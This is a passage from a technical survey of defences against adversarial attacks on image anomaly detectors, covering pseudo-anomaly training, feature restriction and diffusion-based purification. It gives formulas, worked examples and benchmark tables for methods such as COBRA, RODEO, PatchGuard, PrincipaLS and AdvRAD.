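Salehi and colleagues also tried training with an attack on the reconstruction error. This gave a clean AUROC of 0.964, compared with 0.975 when the attack targeted the code, and they conclude that the attack on the code is stronger. But this result only concerns which attack produces better features when used in training. Against a finished detector, the attack on the code was weaker.

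### Where artificial anomalies should lie

Pseudo-anomalies give the training attack a second group of images to alter, but they help only if they are in the right place. Mirzaei, Jafari and colleagues (2024), in *RODEO*, show this with a simple model. In its one-dimensional form, normal inputs follow a bell curve around 0, real anomalies one around $a$, and the training anomalies one around $a'$, each with a standard deviation of 1. A classifier trained on the normal inputs and the training anomalies puts its threshold halfway between them, at $a'/2$. If an attacker can move every input by $\varepsilon$, the error rates are

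$$\text{false alarms}=1-\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{a'}{2}-\varepsilon\right),\qquad \text{missed anomalies}=1-\Phi\!\left(a-\tfrac{a'}{2}-\varepsilon\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. For real anomalies around 4 and a budget of 0.5, the formulas give:

| Training anomalies around | Threshold | False alarms | Missed anomalies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 30.9% | 0.6% |
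| 4 | 2 | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| 6 | 3 | 0.6% | 30.9% |
| 8 | 4 | 0.02% | 69.1% |

Mirzaei and colleagues prove that, for small budgets, the total error grows as the training anomalies move further from the normal data than the real ones. Their theorem does not cover the first row, but by the same formulas, training anomalies too close to the normal data cause false alarms. This is a reason to filter out pseudo-anomalies that still look normal.

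The direction in which training anomalies lie from the normal data also matters. If they all lie on one side, the classifier draws a straight boundary there and misses anomalies on the opposite side. Placing them all around the normal data produces a closed boundary, which lowers the worst-case error from 50% to zero in the idealised case of very narrow bell curves.

An experiment by Mirzaei and colleagues supports the point about distance. Two existing detectors, ALOE and ATD, use everyday photographs as training anomalies for CIFAR-10. Both performed markedly worse, especially under attack, when the researchers replaced those photographs with house numbers, handwritten digits or random noise.

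### Distorting normal images

A cheap source of nearby anomalies is the normal training set itself. Mirzaei, Nafez and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Negative Pairs for Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection*, distort normal images in a method they call COBRA:

1. They choose at least two strong transformations at random, such as shuffling the image like a jigsaw, pasting a piece of it elsewhere, rotating it or blurring it heavily, and apply them in turn.
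2. They compute a feature vector for the result, using a classifier that they trained to recognise which transformation produced an image.
3. They compare this vector with a statistical model of the vectors of undistorted training images. They keep the distorted image only if it is less likely under this model than about 95% of the normal images, and otherwise try again with new transformations.

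COBRA then uses contrastive learning, which trains a network $f$ to give similar vectors to two lightly altered copies of the same image and dissimilar vectors to different images. The standard version pushes apart all pairs of different images, including two normal ones. Mirzaei and colleagues call pairs from the same group spurious negative pairs, because pushing them apart can narrow the gap between normal images and anomalies. To write down their loss, let $c(u,v)$ be the cosine similarity of the vectors that $f$ gives to the images $u$ and $v$, and let $q(u,v)=e^{c(u,v)/t}$, where $t$ is a constant. The loss for one image is then

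$$L_{\text{COBRA}}=-\sum_{i=1}^{2}\ \sum_{p\in P_i}\log\frac{q(x_i,p)-q(x_i,\tilde{x})}{\sum_{r\in P_i\cup N}q(x_i,r)}$$

Here $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the two copies of the image, and $\tilde{x}$ is its pseudo-anomaly. $P_i$ contains the other copy and, during adversarial training, an attacked version of the image. $N$ contains the copies of all other images in the batch, normal or not. The standard contrastive loss is the same formula without the subtracted term.

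A simplified example shows the effect of that term. Suppose $t$ is 0.5 and a normal image has a similarity of 0.9 to its own copy, 0.8 to one other normal image and 0.1 to its pseudo-anomaly. If the similarity to the pseudo-anomaly rises to 0.5, the standard loss increases by 0.12 and COBRA's by 0.49, about four times as much.

If the similarity to the other normal image rises from 0.8 to 0.9 instead, both losses increase by 0.09. COBRA still pushes normal images apart because these pairs remain in the denominator, but it gives more weight to the gap between normal images and pseudo-anomalies. The formula is undefined when an image resembles its pseudo-anomaly more than its own copy, because the numerator is then negative, so an implementation needs a rule for that case.

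Mirzaei and colleagues add an ordinary classification loss, which separates normal images from pseudo-anomalies, and train against ten-step PGD with a budget of 4/255. A test image gets a higher anomaly score the less similar it is to its closest match among the normal training images.

### Generating outliers from words

RODEO creates its training anomalies with an image generator and needs a word for the normal class. For pictures of screws, it works like this:

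1. A language model that places related words close together suggests neighbours of "screw", such as "nail". A filter removes words that are too close in meaning, and the method adds descriptions of damage, such as "broken screw".
2. The generator is a diffusion model, a network that turns noise into an image by removing the noise in steps. RODEO adds noise to a real photograph of a screw and starts from there, with between 30% and 60% of the usual number of steps left to run.
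3. At each step, CLIP steers the image towards one of the new descriptions. CLIP is a pair of networks that turn images and texts into comparable vectors, so the gradient of their similarity shows how to make the picture fit the words better.
4. CLIP then compares the finished image with the original word "screw". If the two match too well, the method discards the image. The limit is the average similarity between photographs from ImageNet and the names of classes they do not belong to.

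Starting from a real photograph keeps the generated image close to the normal data, and changing the words and the amount of noise varies the results. Mirzaei and colleagues then adversarially train a classifier on normal and generated images, using ten-step PGD attacks. They use the classifier's output for the outlier class as the anomaly score.

This procedure is better suited to anomalies where the object itself changes than to small defects, because the generator redraws the whole picture and a scratch affects only a small part of it. That may be why RODEO's AUROC on MVTec AD is only 61.5% even without an attack.

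### Distorting one region and recording where

PatchGuard makes small defects in known places. Nafez and colleagues first find the object in the photograph with Grad-CAM, which shows which parts of an image most influence a network's output. They run it on the original and on three lightly altered copies and multiply the maps, so only regions prominent in all of them remain. They then place a tilted rectangle there, measuring 5% to 30% of the image's width and height, and distort only the pixels inside it.

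They know where the rectangle is, so they know which patches of the image should count as anomalous. They train a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and relates them to each other, to score each patch. The image's overall score is the average of its highest patch scores.

In each layer of the transformer, the new vector of a patch is a weighted average of information from all patches, and the weights, called attention coefficients, add up to 1. PatchGuard adds a term to the training loss that spreads them more evenly:

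$$R(x)=\frac{1}{\sum_{i,j,k}A_{ijk}\cdot\mathbb{1}(A_{ijk}\le\delta)}$$

$A_{ijk}$ is the weight that output patch $j$ gives to input patch $k$ in the $i$-th of several parallel averages. $\mathbb{1}$ limits the sum to weights up to $\delta$, which is one divided by the number of patches, or 0.25 for four patches. For a single output patch with weights of 0.85, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05, the small weights add up to 0.15 and $R$ is about 6.7. With four equal weights, $R$ falls to 1.

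Nafez and colleagues argue that a network is easier to attack when it concentrates its attention on a few patches. Their derivation does not prove this, because it gives only an upper bound on the change an attacker needs, and raising that bound does not necessarily make the attack harder. Their experiment is better evidence. The extra term raised the AUROC on MVTec AD under attack from 60.7% to 71.1%, while lowering the clean AUROC from 89.3% to 88.1%. It also improved robustness on the other three datasets by 8 to 11 percentage points.

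*FrameShield* (2025) applies adversarial training with pseudo-anomalies to weakly supervised video anomaly detection, where real anomalies are available for training but the exact frames that show them are not labelled. The method estimates the missing frame labels and adds exactly labelled synthetic anomalies, made by distorting regions of a video. Across several benchmarks, *FrameShield* reports an average AUROC improvement of nearly 53% under attack. Because the training uses real anomalies, this result is weaker evidence that the approach would work for detectors that have only normal data.

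### Robust features without detector training

*Killing It with Zero-Shot* (Mirzaei, Jafari and colleagues, 2025) presents ZARND, a detector that needs neither pseudo-anomalies nor any training of its own. It uses ResNet-18, an image network, already adversarially trained to classify ImageNet. The network, with its final classification layer removed, turns each image into a feature vector. A test image's anomaly score is the sum of the distances from its vector to the $k$ nearest of the normal training images' vectors.

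Adversarial training on ImageNet included attacks on photographs of many kinds of object, so features that resist those attacks may also resist attacks on objects that count as anomalies for the new detector.

Mirzaei and colleagues tested this by running the same nearest-neighbour detector on features from ordinary pretraining. On CIFAR-10, the AUROC was 93.9% on clean images and 0.0% under PGD with ordinary features, and 89.7% and 62.4% with robust ones. On MVTec AD, it was 74.8% and 0.0% with ordinary features, and 71.6% and 30.1% with robust ones. Since the scoring rule was the same, the gain in robustness comes from the pretraining.

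ZARND's clean result on MVTec AD is far below PatchCore's 99.6% in the same study. PatchCore compares local patches, whereas ZARND compares one vector per image, which a small defect may hardly change.

### Clean and robust results

The table gives each method's AUROC in percent on clean images and under attack, as its developers measured it. All the developers attacked both normal and anomalous test images. Where the table shows two attack budgets, the first applies to MVTec AD and the second to the three datasets of small images.

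| Method | PGD steps | Budget ε | MVTec AD | CIFAR-10 | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COBRA | 1,000 | 2/255 and 4/255 | 89.1 / 75.1 | 83.7 / 62.3 | 92.8 / 96.4 | 93.1 / 89.6 |
| RODEO | 1,000 | 2/255 and 8/255 | 61.5 / 14.9 | 87.4 / 70.2 | 99.4 / 94.6 | 95.6 / 87.2 |
| PatchGuard | 1,000 | 8/255 | 88.1 / 71.1 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| ZARND | 100 | 2/255 and 4/255 | 71.6 / 30.1 | 89.7 / 62.4 | 99.0 / 97.1 | 95.0 / 89.5 |

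PatchGuard's 71.1% is slightly higher than the 68.3% in Khan and Krawczyk's comparison. It averaged 89.3% on clean images and 74.1% under attack over eight industrial and medical datasets. On VisA, it scored 88.5% on clean images and 74.3% under attack with a budget of 8/255, while COBRA scored 75.2% and 73.8% with a budget of 2/255. On Head-CT, a set of brain scans, RODEO scored 87.3% on clean images and 68.6% under attack, and ZARND scored 89.0% and 80.1%, both with a budget of 2/255.

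Almost all of these robust AUROCs are far above those of plain adversarial training, and most are above 0.5. They are not independent confirmations of each other, though, because Mohammad Hossein Rohban of Sharif University of Technology co-wrote the papers on all four methods and on ARAE.

COBRA's AUROC on MNIST is higher under attack (96.4%) than without one (92.8%), and on the carpet photographs in MVTec AD it rises from 60.7% to 84.9%. These results are implausible because an attacker can always submit the unaltered image, so the worst case cannot be better than the clean result. PGD must have moved some scores in the wrong direction, even with 1,000 steps and ten random starts.

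Capping the carpet result at 60.7% would lower COBRA's average on MVTec AD only from 75.1% to 73.5%. A larger concern is that the attack may also have missed harmful changes on other products, where the results did not look odd because the AUROC fell. The strongest of the other attacks that Mirzaei and colleagues ran, Adaptive AutoAttack, gave a similar 74.8%, but a weakness that causes one gradient-based attack to miss harmful changes can also affect another.

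Adversarial training also lowers performance on clean data. When Mirzaei and colleagues trained COBRA without attacks, its average clean AUROC over ten datasets was 90.7%, compared with 84.1% when they trained it with them. The adversarially trained version would be the worse choice for a factory that has no reason to expect manipulated images.

### What the pseudo-anomalies contribute

An experiment in the COBRA study changes only the source of the pseudo-anomalies. One alternative, Dream-OOD, generates them with Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained on some five billion images. The table shows the clean and robust AUROC in percent.

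| Pseudo-anomalies | MVTec AD | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.6 / 10.8 | 72.8 / 32.5 | 78.6 / 50.3 | 82.4 / 71.7 |
| Rotated images | 61.4 / 12.9 | 82.7 / 58.2 | 82.9 / 60.7 | 89.5 / 82.6 |
| Cut and pasted pieces | 86.2 / 70.8 | 67.5 / 43.4 | 69.4 / 53.8 | 86.3 / 78.5 |
| Dream-OOD | 68.6 / 36.4 | 87.3 / 64.1 | 75.2 / 57.8 | 76.4 / 68.5 |
| COBRA's mixture | 89.1 / 75.1 | 85.2 / 57.0 | 83.7 / 62.3 | 93.1 / 89.6 |

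COBRA's robustness on MVTec AD depends almost entirely on the pseudo-anomalies, which raise the AUROC under attack from 10.8% to 75.1%. On CIFAR-10, they raise it by only 12 percentage points.

The best kind of pseudo-anomaly depends on the data. On MVTec AD, cutting and pasting alone produces most of the gain, and a misplaced piece looks rather like a real defect there. Rotation achieves almost nothing on that dataset, probably because rotating a screw doesn't make it defective. On CIFAR-10, rotation works better than cutting and pasting. COBRA's mixture gives the best robust result on three of the four datasets, but on ImageNet three other sources of pseudo-anomalies, including simple rotation, beat it.

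The loss function contributed less. With COBRA's pseudo-anomalies and the standard contrastive loss, robust AUROC on MVTec AD was 58.7%. Switching to COBRA's contrastive loss raised it to 68.2%, and adding a classification loss raised it further to 75.1%.

Mirzaei and colleagues made a similar comparison for RODEO on six datasets. The average robust AUROC was 7.1% with random noise as training anomalies, 36.5% with ImageNet photographs and 65.6% with RODEO's generated images. On CIFAR-10, the photographs did almost as well as the generated images, with 69.3% against 70.2%. The generated images helped much more where everyday photographs look nothing like the normal data, raising the robust AUROC from 42.8% to 94.6% on MNIST and from 1.3% to 68.6% on Head-CT.

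Replacing the pseudo-anomalies had a smaller effect in PatchGuard. Its robust AUROC on MVTec AD was 71.1% with its own pseudo-anomalies and between 60.3% and 66.5% with four other ways of making them. With the pseudo-anomalies from GLASS, it was 62.0%, although GLASS itself reached only 26.7% after adversarial training. Most of PatchGuard's advantage over GLASS must therefore come from the rest of the system, such as the transformer and the way Nafez and colleagues train it.

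### Anomalies unlike the artificial ones

A detector trained on pseudo-anomalies might resist attacks only on anomalies that resemble them. Tests on MVTec AD partly address this, because the defects are real and absent from the training data. COBRA's robustness there is very uneven, with an AUROC under attack of 99.5% on metal grids but 55.8% on capsules, 53.2% on pills and 36.4% on screws.

A harder test takes the anomalies from a different dataset. Mirzaei and colleagues ran it on both COBRA and ZARND at a budget of 4/255. ZARND is a useful comparison because it has no pseudo-anomalies that could bias it towards certain kinds of anomaly. The table again shows clean and robust AUROC in percent. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and CIFAR-100 is similar to CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

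| Normal data | Anomalies | COBRA | ZARND |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 76.0 / 63.3 | 76.6 / 40.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 98.5 / 78.6 | 84.3 / 48.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | MNIST | 80.8 / 85.8 | 99.4 / 95.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | Fashion-MNIST | 82.8 / 75.7 | 98.2 / 89.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 48.7 / 27.5 | 64.6 / 26.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 93.2 / 49.4 | 70.0 / 32.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | MNIST | 77.8 / 54.1 | 87.0 / 61.7 |
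| CIFAR-100 | Fashion-MNIST | 58.2 / 32.9 | 97.3 / 85.8 |

COBRA's robustness carries over to some unfamiliar anomalies. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data, it stays above 60% under attack on all four other datasets. It outperforms ZARND in most cases on colour photographs, even though the attack on COBRA used ten times as many steps.

ZARND does better than COBRA on greyscale digits and clothing, even without an attack. These images should be easy to tell from colour photographs, yet COBRA's clean AUROC for clothing against CIFAR-100 is only 58.2%. This is probably because COBRA was trained on colour photographs and distorted versions of them, so the network learned little about other kinds of images.

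RODEO did better on average when Mirzaei and colleagues tested it on anomalies from various unrelated datasets. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data, its AUROC was 93.2% on clean images and 69.5% under PGD; with CIFAR-100, it was 88.1% and 64.7%. RODEO did worse on anomalies very similar to the normal data. When they split CIFAR-100 at random into 60% normal data and 40% anomalies, its AUROC was 64.1% on clean images and 35.3% under attack.

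## Purifying inputs and restricting features

Purification moves an input, or the features a network computes from it, back towards normal data before scoring, so that less of the attacker's change affects the score. It does not depend on pseudo-anomalies, whereas training on them prepares a detector mainly for anomalies like those its developers made.

One-class detectors can restrict their features more than classifiers can. A classifier for animals and vehicles has to keep every feature that separates its classes, but a detector trained on photographs of screws only needs the features that represent screws. It can discard the others, along with any part of the attack they contain.

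Lo and colleagues tested this difference by building PrincipaLS, which reduces features to a few numbers, into a CIFAR-10 classifier. Accuracy on clean images fell to 36.0%, compared with 83.3% for adversarial training alone and 94.0% for no defence. Accuracy under PGD was 30.6%, compared with 51.2% for adversarial training alone. But in autoencoders that each learned a single CIFAR-10 class, PrincipaLS improved both clean and robust AUROC.

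Purification may erase the anomaly along with the attack, because images of normal screws contain neither scratches nor adversarial perturbations. Whether this matters depends on how the detector computes its score. An autoencoder compares the input with its reconstruction, so a scratch missing from the reconstruction raises the score. A detector that scores only the purified image misses the defect, because the scratch is no longer there.

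### Searching for a better code: APAE

The Approximate Projection Autoencoder (APAE) of Goodge and colleagues changes how an autoencoder computes its score at test time. In an ordinary autoencoder, a small change to the input can move the encoder's output a long way, and the decoder then has to work from a bad code. APAE treats the encoder's output as a first guess and improves it by gradient descent:

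$$z^{t+1}=z^{t}-\alpha\,\nabla_z\,\|x-D(z^{t})\|^2$$

Here $z^t$ is the code after $t$ steps, $D$ is the decoder and $\alpha$ is the step size. The input $x$ and the network's parameters stay fixed.

Suppose the decoder can only produce pairs of equal numbers, so $D(z)=(z,z)$. The input is $(1,3)$ and the encoder outputs $z=1$, which gives the reconstruction $(1,1)$ and an error of 2. With a step size of 0.1, the search moves $z$ to 1.4, then to 1.64, and on towards 2, where the error is about 1.41. If an attacker pushed the encoder's output to 5 while barely changing the input, the search would still end close to 2.

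The goal of the search is the projection of $x$, which is the closest output the decoder can produce. Let $m(x)$ be the distance from $x$ to that output. If an attacker replaces $x$ with $x'$, the decoder can still produce the same output, and its distance from $x'$ is at most $m(x)+\|x'-x\|$. The same argument works in the other direction, so

$$|m(x')-m(x)|\le\|x'-x\|$$

An attacker who moves the input by a small distance can therefore change this error only by the same small distance.

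This is weaker protection than it sounds. In a 32 by 32 image, changing every pixel by 25/255 is a straight-line distance of about 3.1, about the same as getting ten pixels completely wrong. The search may also stop at a code that is better only than its immediate neighbours, in which case the inequality may not hold for the score APAE reports.

Another limitation is that the search lowers the reconstruction errors of both anomalies and normal inputs, so it cannot restore a disguised anomaly's high score. It improves the ranking only if the errors of normal inputs fall more than those of anomalies.

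APAE also reweights the errors of individual features, such as the sensors of an industrial plant. It replaces the error $J_i$ of feature $i$ with

$$\hat J_i=\frac{J_i}{c+\tilde J_i}$$

where $\tilde J_i$ is the median error for that feature and $c$ is a very small constant. Suppose a flow sensor has a median error of 0.5 and a pressure sensor one of 0.01. An error of 0.6 on the flow sensor then counts as 1.2, while an error of only 0.05 on the pressure sensor counts as 5. Without the weights, the flow sensor would dominate the score simply because it is hard to reconstruct. This makes detection more accurate, but does not necessarily make it more robust unless combined with the search.

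SOAP, a defence designed for classifiers, also runs a search at test time, but it changes the input instead of the code. It alters the image so that the network does better on an extra task that needs no labels. Lo and colleagues tested a version in which the task was to recognise how far an image had been rotated.

### Keeping eight numbers: PrincipaLS

PrincipaLS restricts the code with a few matrix operations and no search. It uses principal component analysis (PCA), a standard method for finding the directions in which data vary most. The encoder turns a 32 by 32 image into a grid of 16 positions, each with a vector of several hundred numbers. Let $Z$ be the matrix with one row for each position. The two forward steps are

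$$z_V=(Z-\mu_V)\,u_V,\qquad z_S=U_S^{\top}(z_V-\mu_S)$$

and the two inverse steps are

$$\hat z_V=U_S\,z_S+\mu_S,\qquad \hat Z=\hat z_V\,u_V^{\top}+\mu_V$$

In words:

1. Subtract the mean vector $\mu_V$ from the vector at each position, and measure how far the result extends along one principal vector $u_V$. This leaves one number per position.
2. Treat these 16 numbers as a small map. Subtract the mean map $\mu_S$ and express the rest as a mixture of eight principal maps, the columns of $U_S$. This leaves eight numbers for the whole image.
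3. Rebuild the map of 16 numbers from these eight.
4. Multiply the principal vector by the number at each position and add the mean vector back. The decoder reconstructs the image from the result, $\hat Z$.

In a two-dimensional example, the mean is zero and the principal vector is $(0.6, 0.8)$. The first step turns the vector $(3,4)$ into the number 5, which the last step turns back into $(3,4)$. If an attack moves the vector at a right angle to the principal vector, to $(2.2, 4.6)$, the number is still 5, so the first step has removed the change. If the attack instead moves the vector along the principal vector, to $(3.6, 4.8)$, the number becomes 6 and the last step restores the whole change.

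PrincipaLS learns the means, the principal vector and the principal maps together with the network. At each training step, it computes them for the current batch of images and moves the stored versions slightly towards the new ones. The stored versions stay fixed after training, so a test image cannot influence them. An attacker can still influence the eight numbers, which is one reason Lo and colleagues add adversarial training.

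The table gives clean AUROC and AUROC under PGD for an autoencoder with each defence. The attack altered both normal and anomalous images.

| Dataset | Undefended | APAE | SOAP | PrincipaLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.964 / 0.051 | 0.925 / 0.104 | 0.940 / 0.504 | 0.973 / 0.706 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.892 / 0.088 | 0.861 / 0.174 | 0.876 / 0.475 | 0.909 / 0.613 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.550 / 0.034 | 0.552 / 0.097 | 0.546 / 0.131 | 0.577 / 0.246 |
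| MVTec AD | 0.667 / 0.032 | 0.621 / 0.058 | 0.540 / 0.092 | 0.638 / 0.243 |
| ShanghaiTech | 0.523 / 0.034 | 0.510 / 0.048 | 0.432 / 0.002 | 0.498 / 0.223 |

PrincipaLS was the most robust on every dataset, but its AUROC under attack was above 0.5 only on the two sets of simple greyscale images. APAE helped little on any dataset. The test was harder than the one it was designed for, because Goodge and colleagues had attacked only anomalies, in sensor data. SOAP came second on four datasets, but on ShanghaiTech it did worse than no defence, both with and without the attack.

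PrincipaLS also has mixed results on clean data. On MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, it detected anomalies slightly better than the undefended autoencoder. Lo and colleagues attribute this to how it forces every input towards the normal class. For example, when they trained it on the digit 2, it reconstructed all other digits as a 2, so their reconstruction errors were large. But its clean AUROC was 0.029 lower on MVTec AD and 0.025 lower on ShanghaiTech than without a defence. A code of eight numbers may be too small to capture the normal variation in such images.

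PrincipaLS did not protect against all attacks. When the attacker computed the changes to the image on a substitute model, its AUROC on MVTec AD was 0.542, compared with 0.595 for the undefended autoencoder. On the same dataset, an attack limited to a frame around the image reduced the AUROC of PrincipaLS to 0.164, compared with 0.456 for SOAP.

The choice of autoencoder had little effect on these gains. With PrincipaLS attached to seven different detectors, the AUROC under PGD ranged from 0.599 to 0.741 on MNIST and from 0.242 to 0.252 on CIFAR-10.

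### Which restrictions help

Lo and colleagues added the parts of PrincipaLS one at a time to find out where the gain comes from. They also tested feature denoising, which averages similar features across the image, as an alternative to the principal maps. All values are AUROC under PGD.

| Defence | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training only | 0.357 | 0.368 | 0.145 |
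| With the principal vector | 0.566 | 0.499 | 0.215 |
| With the principal vector and feature denoising | 0.582 | 0.505 | 0.215 |
| With the principal vector and the principal maps | 0.706 | 0.613 | 0.246 |

The principal vector accounts for more than half of the gain on all three datasets. The principal maps add much more than feature denoising does, which suggests that maps learned from normal images work better here than general smoothing.

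Enlarging the code mostly helped the attacker. On MNIST, increasing the number of principal vectors from one to 64 lowered the AUROC under PGD from 0.706 to 0.557, while clean AUROC hardly changed (from 0.973 to 0.971). An intermediate number of maps worked best. One map lost so much information that even clean AUROC fell to 0.937, and AUROC under PGD fell to 0.549. Twelve maps matched the clean AUROC of eight but had a lower AUROC under PGD, at 0.667.

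With PrincipaLS, the average distance between the codes of clean and attacked images was also about a thousand times smaller than with the other defences, but the AUROC on CIFAR-10 still fell to 0.246. How far the attack moves the code matters only relative to the differences between normal and anomalous images, and PrincipaLS makes those differences smaller too.

Restricting the code should become harder as normal data become more varied. When Lo and colleagues defined two digits, 0 and 2, as normal, PrincipaLS had an AUROC of 0.954 on clean images but only 0.412 under PGD. Adversarial training alone scored 0.052 under PGD, almost the same as no defence. A factory that makes several versions of a part may therefore get less protection than the results for single digits suggest.

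### Why a purifier in front of a detector failed

Diffusion models, which learn to remove noise, offer a more flexible way to purify images. A defender can add noise to an attacked image to drown out the attacker's changes, then have the model remove both. DiffPure does this before passing an image to a classifier. *Adversarially Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection Through Diffusion Model* (Cao, Lin and Chen, 2024) places DiffPure in front of CFA, a detector that compares an image's features with those of normal images.

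CFA scores only the purified image, so the purifier has to remove the attack and leave the defect in place. The amount of noise controls how much the purifier removes. The table gives clean and robust AUROC in percent for different numbers of noise steps (the maximum is 1,000). The attack was PGD with a budget of 2/255. BTAD is a set of photographs of three industrial products.

| Noise steps before CFA | Toothbrushes (MVTec AD) | MVTec AD, average | BTAD, average |
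|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 / 0 | 99.2 / 0.2 | 94.3 / 15.2 |
| 5 | 93.6 / 32.2 | 93.2 / 22.7 | 93.2 / 41.8 |
| 25 | 95.0 / 47.8 | 89.6 / 42.4 | 92.1 / 68.5 |
| 50 | 87.5 / 50.6 | 85.3 / 50.3 | 91.2 / 72.8 |
| 100 | 74.7 / 34.2 | 78.7 / 53.2 | 89.8 / 74.6 |
| 200 | 47.5 / 9.4 | 68.3 / 50.0 | 86.4 / 72.9 |
| 300 | 36.4 / 19.7 | 63.0 / 49.6 | 77.7 / 61.6 |

Five purification steps leave most defects intact, but they also leave much of the attack in place. With 300 steps, clean AUROC on MVTec AD falls to 63.0% because the purifier removes many of the defects that CFA should detect. The best robust result on that dataset, 53.2%, comes with a drop of about 20 percentage points in clean AUROC.

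The trade-off is milder on BTAD, where 100 noise steps lowered clean AUROC by 4.5 points and raised robust AUROC by 59.4. How much a purifier harms detection therefore depends on the products and their defects, since a faint colour stain on leather is easier to remove by accident than a missing part.

### The purifier as detector: AdvRAD

Cao and colleagues solve this problem by leaving out the separate detector. Their method, AdvRAD, purifies an image and uses the difference between the original and purified images as the anomaly score. The purifier no longer has to distinguish attacks from defects, because erasing a defect raises the score.

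AdvRAD trains the diffusion model on normal images only. At test time, it adds noise to the image $x$:

$$x_k=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_k}\,x+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_k}\,e$$

Here $k$ is the number of noise steps, $e$ is random noise with a standard deviation of 1, and $\bar\alpha_k$ falls from nearly 1 towards 0 as $k$ grows. If $\bar\alpha_k$ is 0.9, for example, the pixel values shrink by about 5% and the added noise has a standard deviation of 0.32, far larger than an attack's 2/255. The network then estimates the noise, and AdvRAD subtracts this estimate $\hat e$ to get the purified image:

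$$\tilde x=\frac{x_k-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_k}\,\hat e}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_k}}$$

Putting the formula for $x_k$ into this one gives

$$x-\tilde x=\sqrt{\frac{1-\bar\alpha_k}{\bar\alpha_k}}\,(\hat e-e)$$

The anomaly score depends on how wrong the noise estimate is. For a normal image, the estimate should be accurate and the difference small. For a scratched part, the estimate includes some of the scratch, because the network has learned to remove whatever does not fit a normal image. The attacker cannot remove a visible scratch from the input within the budget, so they have to hide it by making it reappear in the purified image, which the added noise makes difficult.

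AdvRAD uses 100 noise steps in the main experiments. Too few steps could leave the attack or the defect in the image, while too many would erase the general shape of the product, and the model could no longer reconstruct a normal image accurately.

AdvRAD compares an image with its reconstruction at full, half, quarter and eighth resolution, averages the four error maps and smooths the result. It then subtracts the average error map of normal training images, so that edges and textures that are always hard to reconstruct count for less. The largest remaining deviation is the anomaly score.

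On MVTec AD, AdvRAD had an AUROC of 93.9% on clean images and 81.1% under PGD with a budget of 2/255. It scored 96.3% and 81.3% on VisA, and 93.2% and 87.8% on BTAD. The same attack reduced the undefended detectors in the comparison to 2.3% or less on MVTec AD. CFA reached 99.2% on clean MVTec AD images, so choosing AdvRAD over it lowers clean AUROC by about five points, although Cao and colleagues describe AdvRAD's clean performance as on par with the best existing detectors.

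Scoring the difference is better on average, but not for every product. AdvRAD's robust AUROC on MVTec AD was 99.6% for metal grids but only 39.0% for pills and 38.9% for cables. DiffPure in front of CFA reached 63.4% on cables with 300 noise steps, and it slightly outperformed AdvRAD on pills and transistors at some settings.

AdvRAD adds new random noise each time it processes an image, so ordinary PGD may follow gradients that no longer apply to the next noise draw. An attack that averages gradients over many draws is a fairer test.

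A diffusion model does not by itself make a detector robust. AnoDDPM, a method for medical images, also adds noise to an image, removes it and compares the result with the original, but it uses simplex noise, which has smooth patterns instead of independent values at each pixel. Cao and colleagues tested AnoDDPM with the same one-step noise removal and scoring rule as AdvRAD. Its AUROC on MVTec AD was 84.0% on clean images and 23.1% under attack, which suggests the kind of noise matters a great deal.

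Adversarially trained detectors were also less robust than AdvRAD in this study. On BTAD, CFA reached a robust AUROC of 26.4% with adversarial training, and FastFlow, another detector based on image features, reached 4.9%.

Cao and colleagues also tested APAE and PrincipaLS on MVTec AD, and unlike in the earlier comparison, APAE did better. APAE scored 64.7% on clean images and 29.9% under PGD, while PrincipaLS scored 46.4% and 16.0%. Both studies used a budget of 2/255, but Lo and colleagues shrank the images to 32 by 32 pixels, whereas Cao and colleagues used 256 by 256.

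The larger image size may explain why PrincipaLS did so badly. The same encoder would produce a grid of 1,024 positions instead of 16, and eight principal maps would keep much less of the image. Since PrincipaLS scored below chance even without an attack, its result under attack here is weak evidence about the defence. Neither study found APAE or PrincipaLS robust on industrial photographs.

### Correcting features with a few normal images

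The most recent of these defences is for few-shot detectors, like the DINOv2-based one that Khan and Krawczyk attacked using their DistanceProbe. The defence has two parts, PatchShift and FeaturePurifier, and leaves DINOv2 unchanged.

PatchShift makes use of the fixed grid by which DINOv2 divides an image into patches of 14 by 14 pixels. An attacker computes the changes for this grid, so moving the image by a few pixels spreads them over different patches and should weaken them. PatchShift works as follows:

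1. It makes eight versions of the image. One is unshifted, and the others have up to seven rows and seven columns of pixels cut off at the top and left, chosen at random.
2. It crops each version so that it divides evenly into patches, and scores all the patches against the memory bank.
3. It resizes the eight maps of patch scores to the same grid and takes the median at each position.
4. It smooths the result by replacing each score with the median of the surrounding 3 by 3 patches.

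The median limits the effect of shifts that fail to disrupt the attack. If a normal patch scores between 0.10 and 0.14 in six versions but 0.60 and 0.70 in the other two, the mean is about 0.25, while the median stays below 0.14. However, the smoothing would hide a defect that raises the score of just one patch, because the eight patches around it would determine its smoothed score.

FeaturePurifier then corrects the patch vectors before the nearest-neighbour search. It is a small network that adds a correction to each vector $p$:

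$$h(p)=p+V_2\,[V_1p+c_1]_+ +c_2$$

The matrices $V_1$ and $V_2$ and the vectors $c_1$ and $c_2$ are learned, and $[\cdot]_+$ replaces negative numbers with zero. $V_2$ and $c_2$ start at zero, so the network leaves every vector unchanged until training begins. Training minimises

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\|h(\tilde p_n)-p_n\|^2+\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\|h(p_n)-p_n\|^2$$

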